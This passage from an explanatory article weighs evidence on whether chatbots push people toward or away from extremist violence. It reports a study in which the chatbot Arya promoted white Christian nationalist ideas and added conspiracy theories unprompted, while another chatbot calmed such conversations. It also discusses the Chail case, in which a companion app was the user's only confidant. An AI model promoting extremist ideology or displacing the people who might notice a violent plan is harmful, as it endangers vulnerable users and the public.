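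Of the chatbots in the study, Arya came closest to promoting a cause. It put forward white Christian nationalist ideas on every subject the analysts raised, and often added conspiracy theories they had not mentioned. It also recommended legal political action. Nobody has shown that its users went on to join a group or commit violence.

### When a chatbot might hold someone back

Chatbots could also draw people away from violence. In the study, Claude was the only chatbot that consistently calmed the conversation. It pointed out to users where their ideas were heading and encouraged them to talk to someone they trusted. Dukić and colleagues suggest that chatbots could help professionals who work with people at risk of extremism. But the evidence that chatbots can help has the same weakness as the evidence of harm, because the analysts had no violent intentions to give up. The experiments on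 conspiracy theories are again better evidence, though they did not show a fall in support for violence.

A companion app might also replace the extremist forum where someone would otherwise spend every evening. The app would probably disagree with them at least occasionally, and it could not introduce them to an experienced bomb-maker. Less contact with other extremists could plausibly reduce the danger, as the British study of offenders recruited online suggests, but nobody seems to have measured whether chatbots have this effect.

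The result would depend on whom the chatbot replaced. A person who stops talking to extremists may become less dangerous, but one who stops confiding in family or friends may lose the people most likely to notice a plan and intervene. Chail told his relatives that he was leaving to train with the Royal Marines, and wrote that he had been lying to almost everyone except Sarai. Without the app, he might have confided in someone who would have called the police. He might also have told no one, since his journal mentioned no human confidant.
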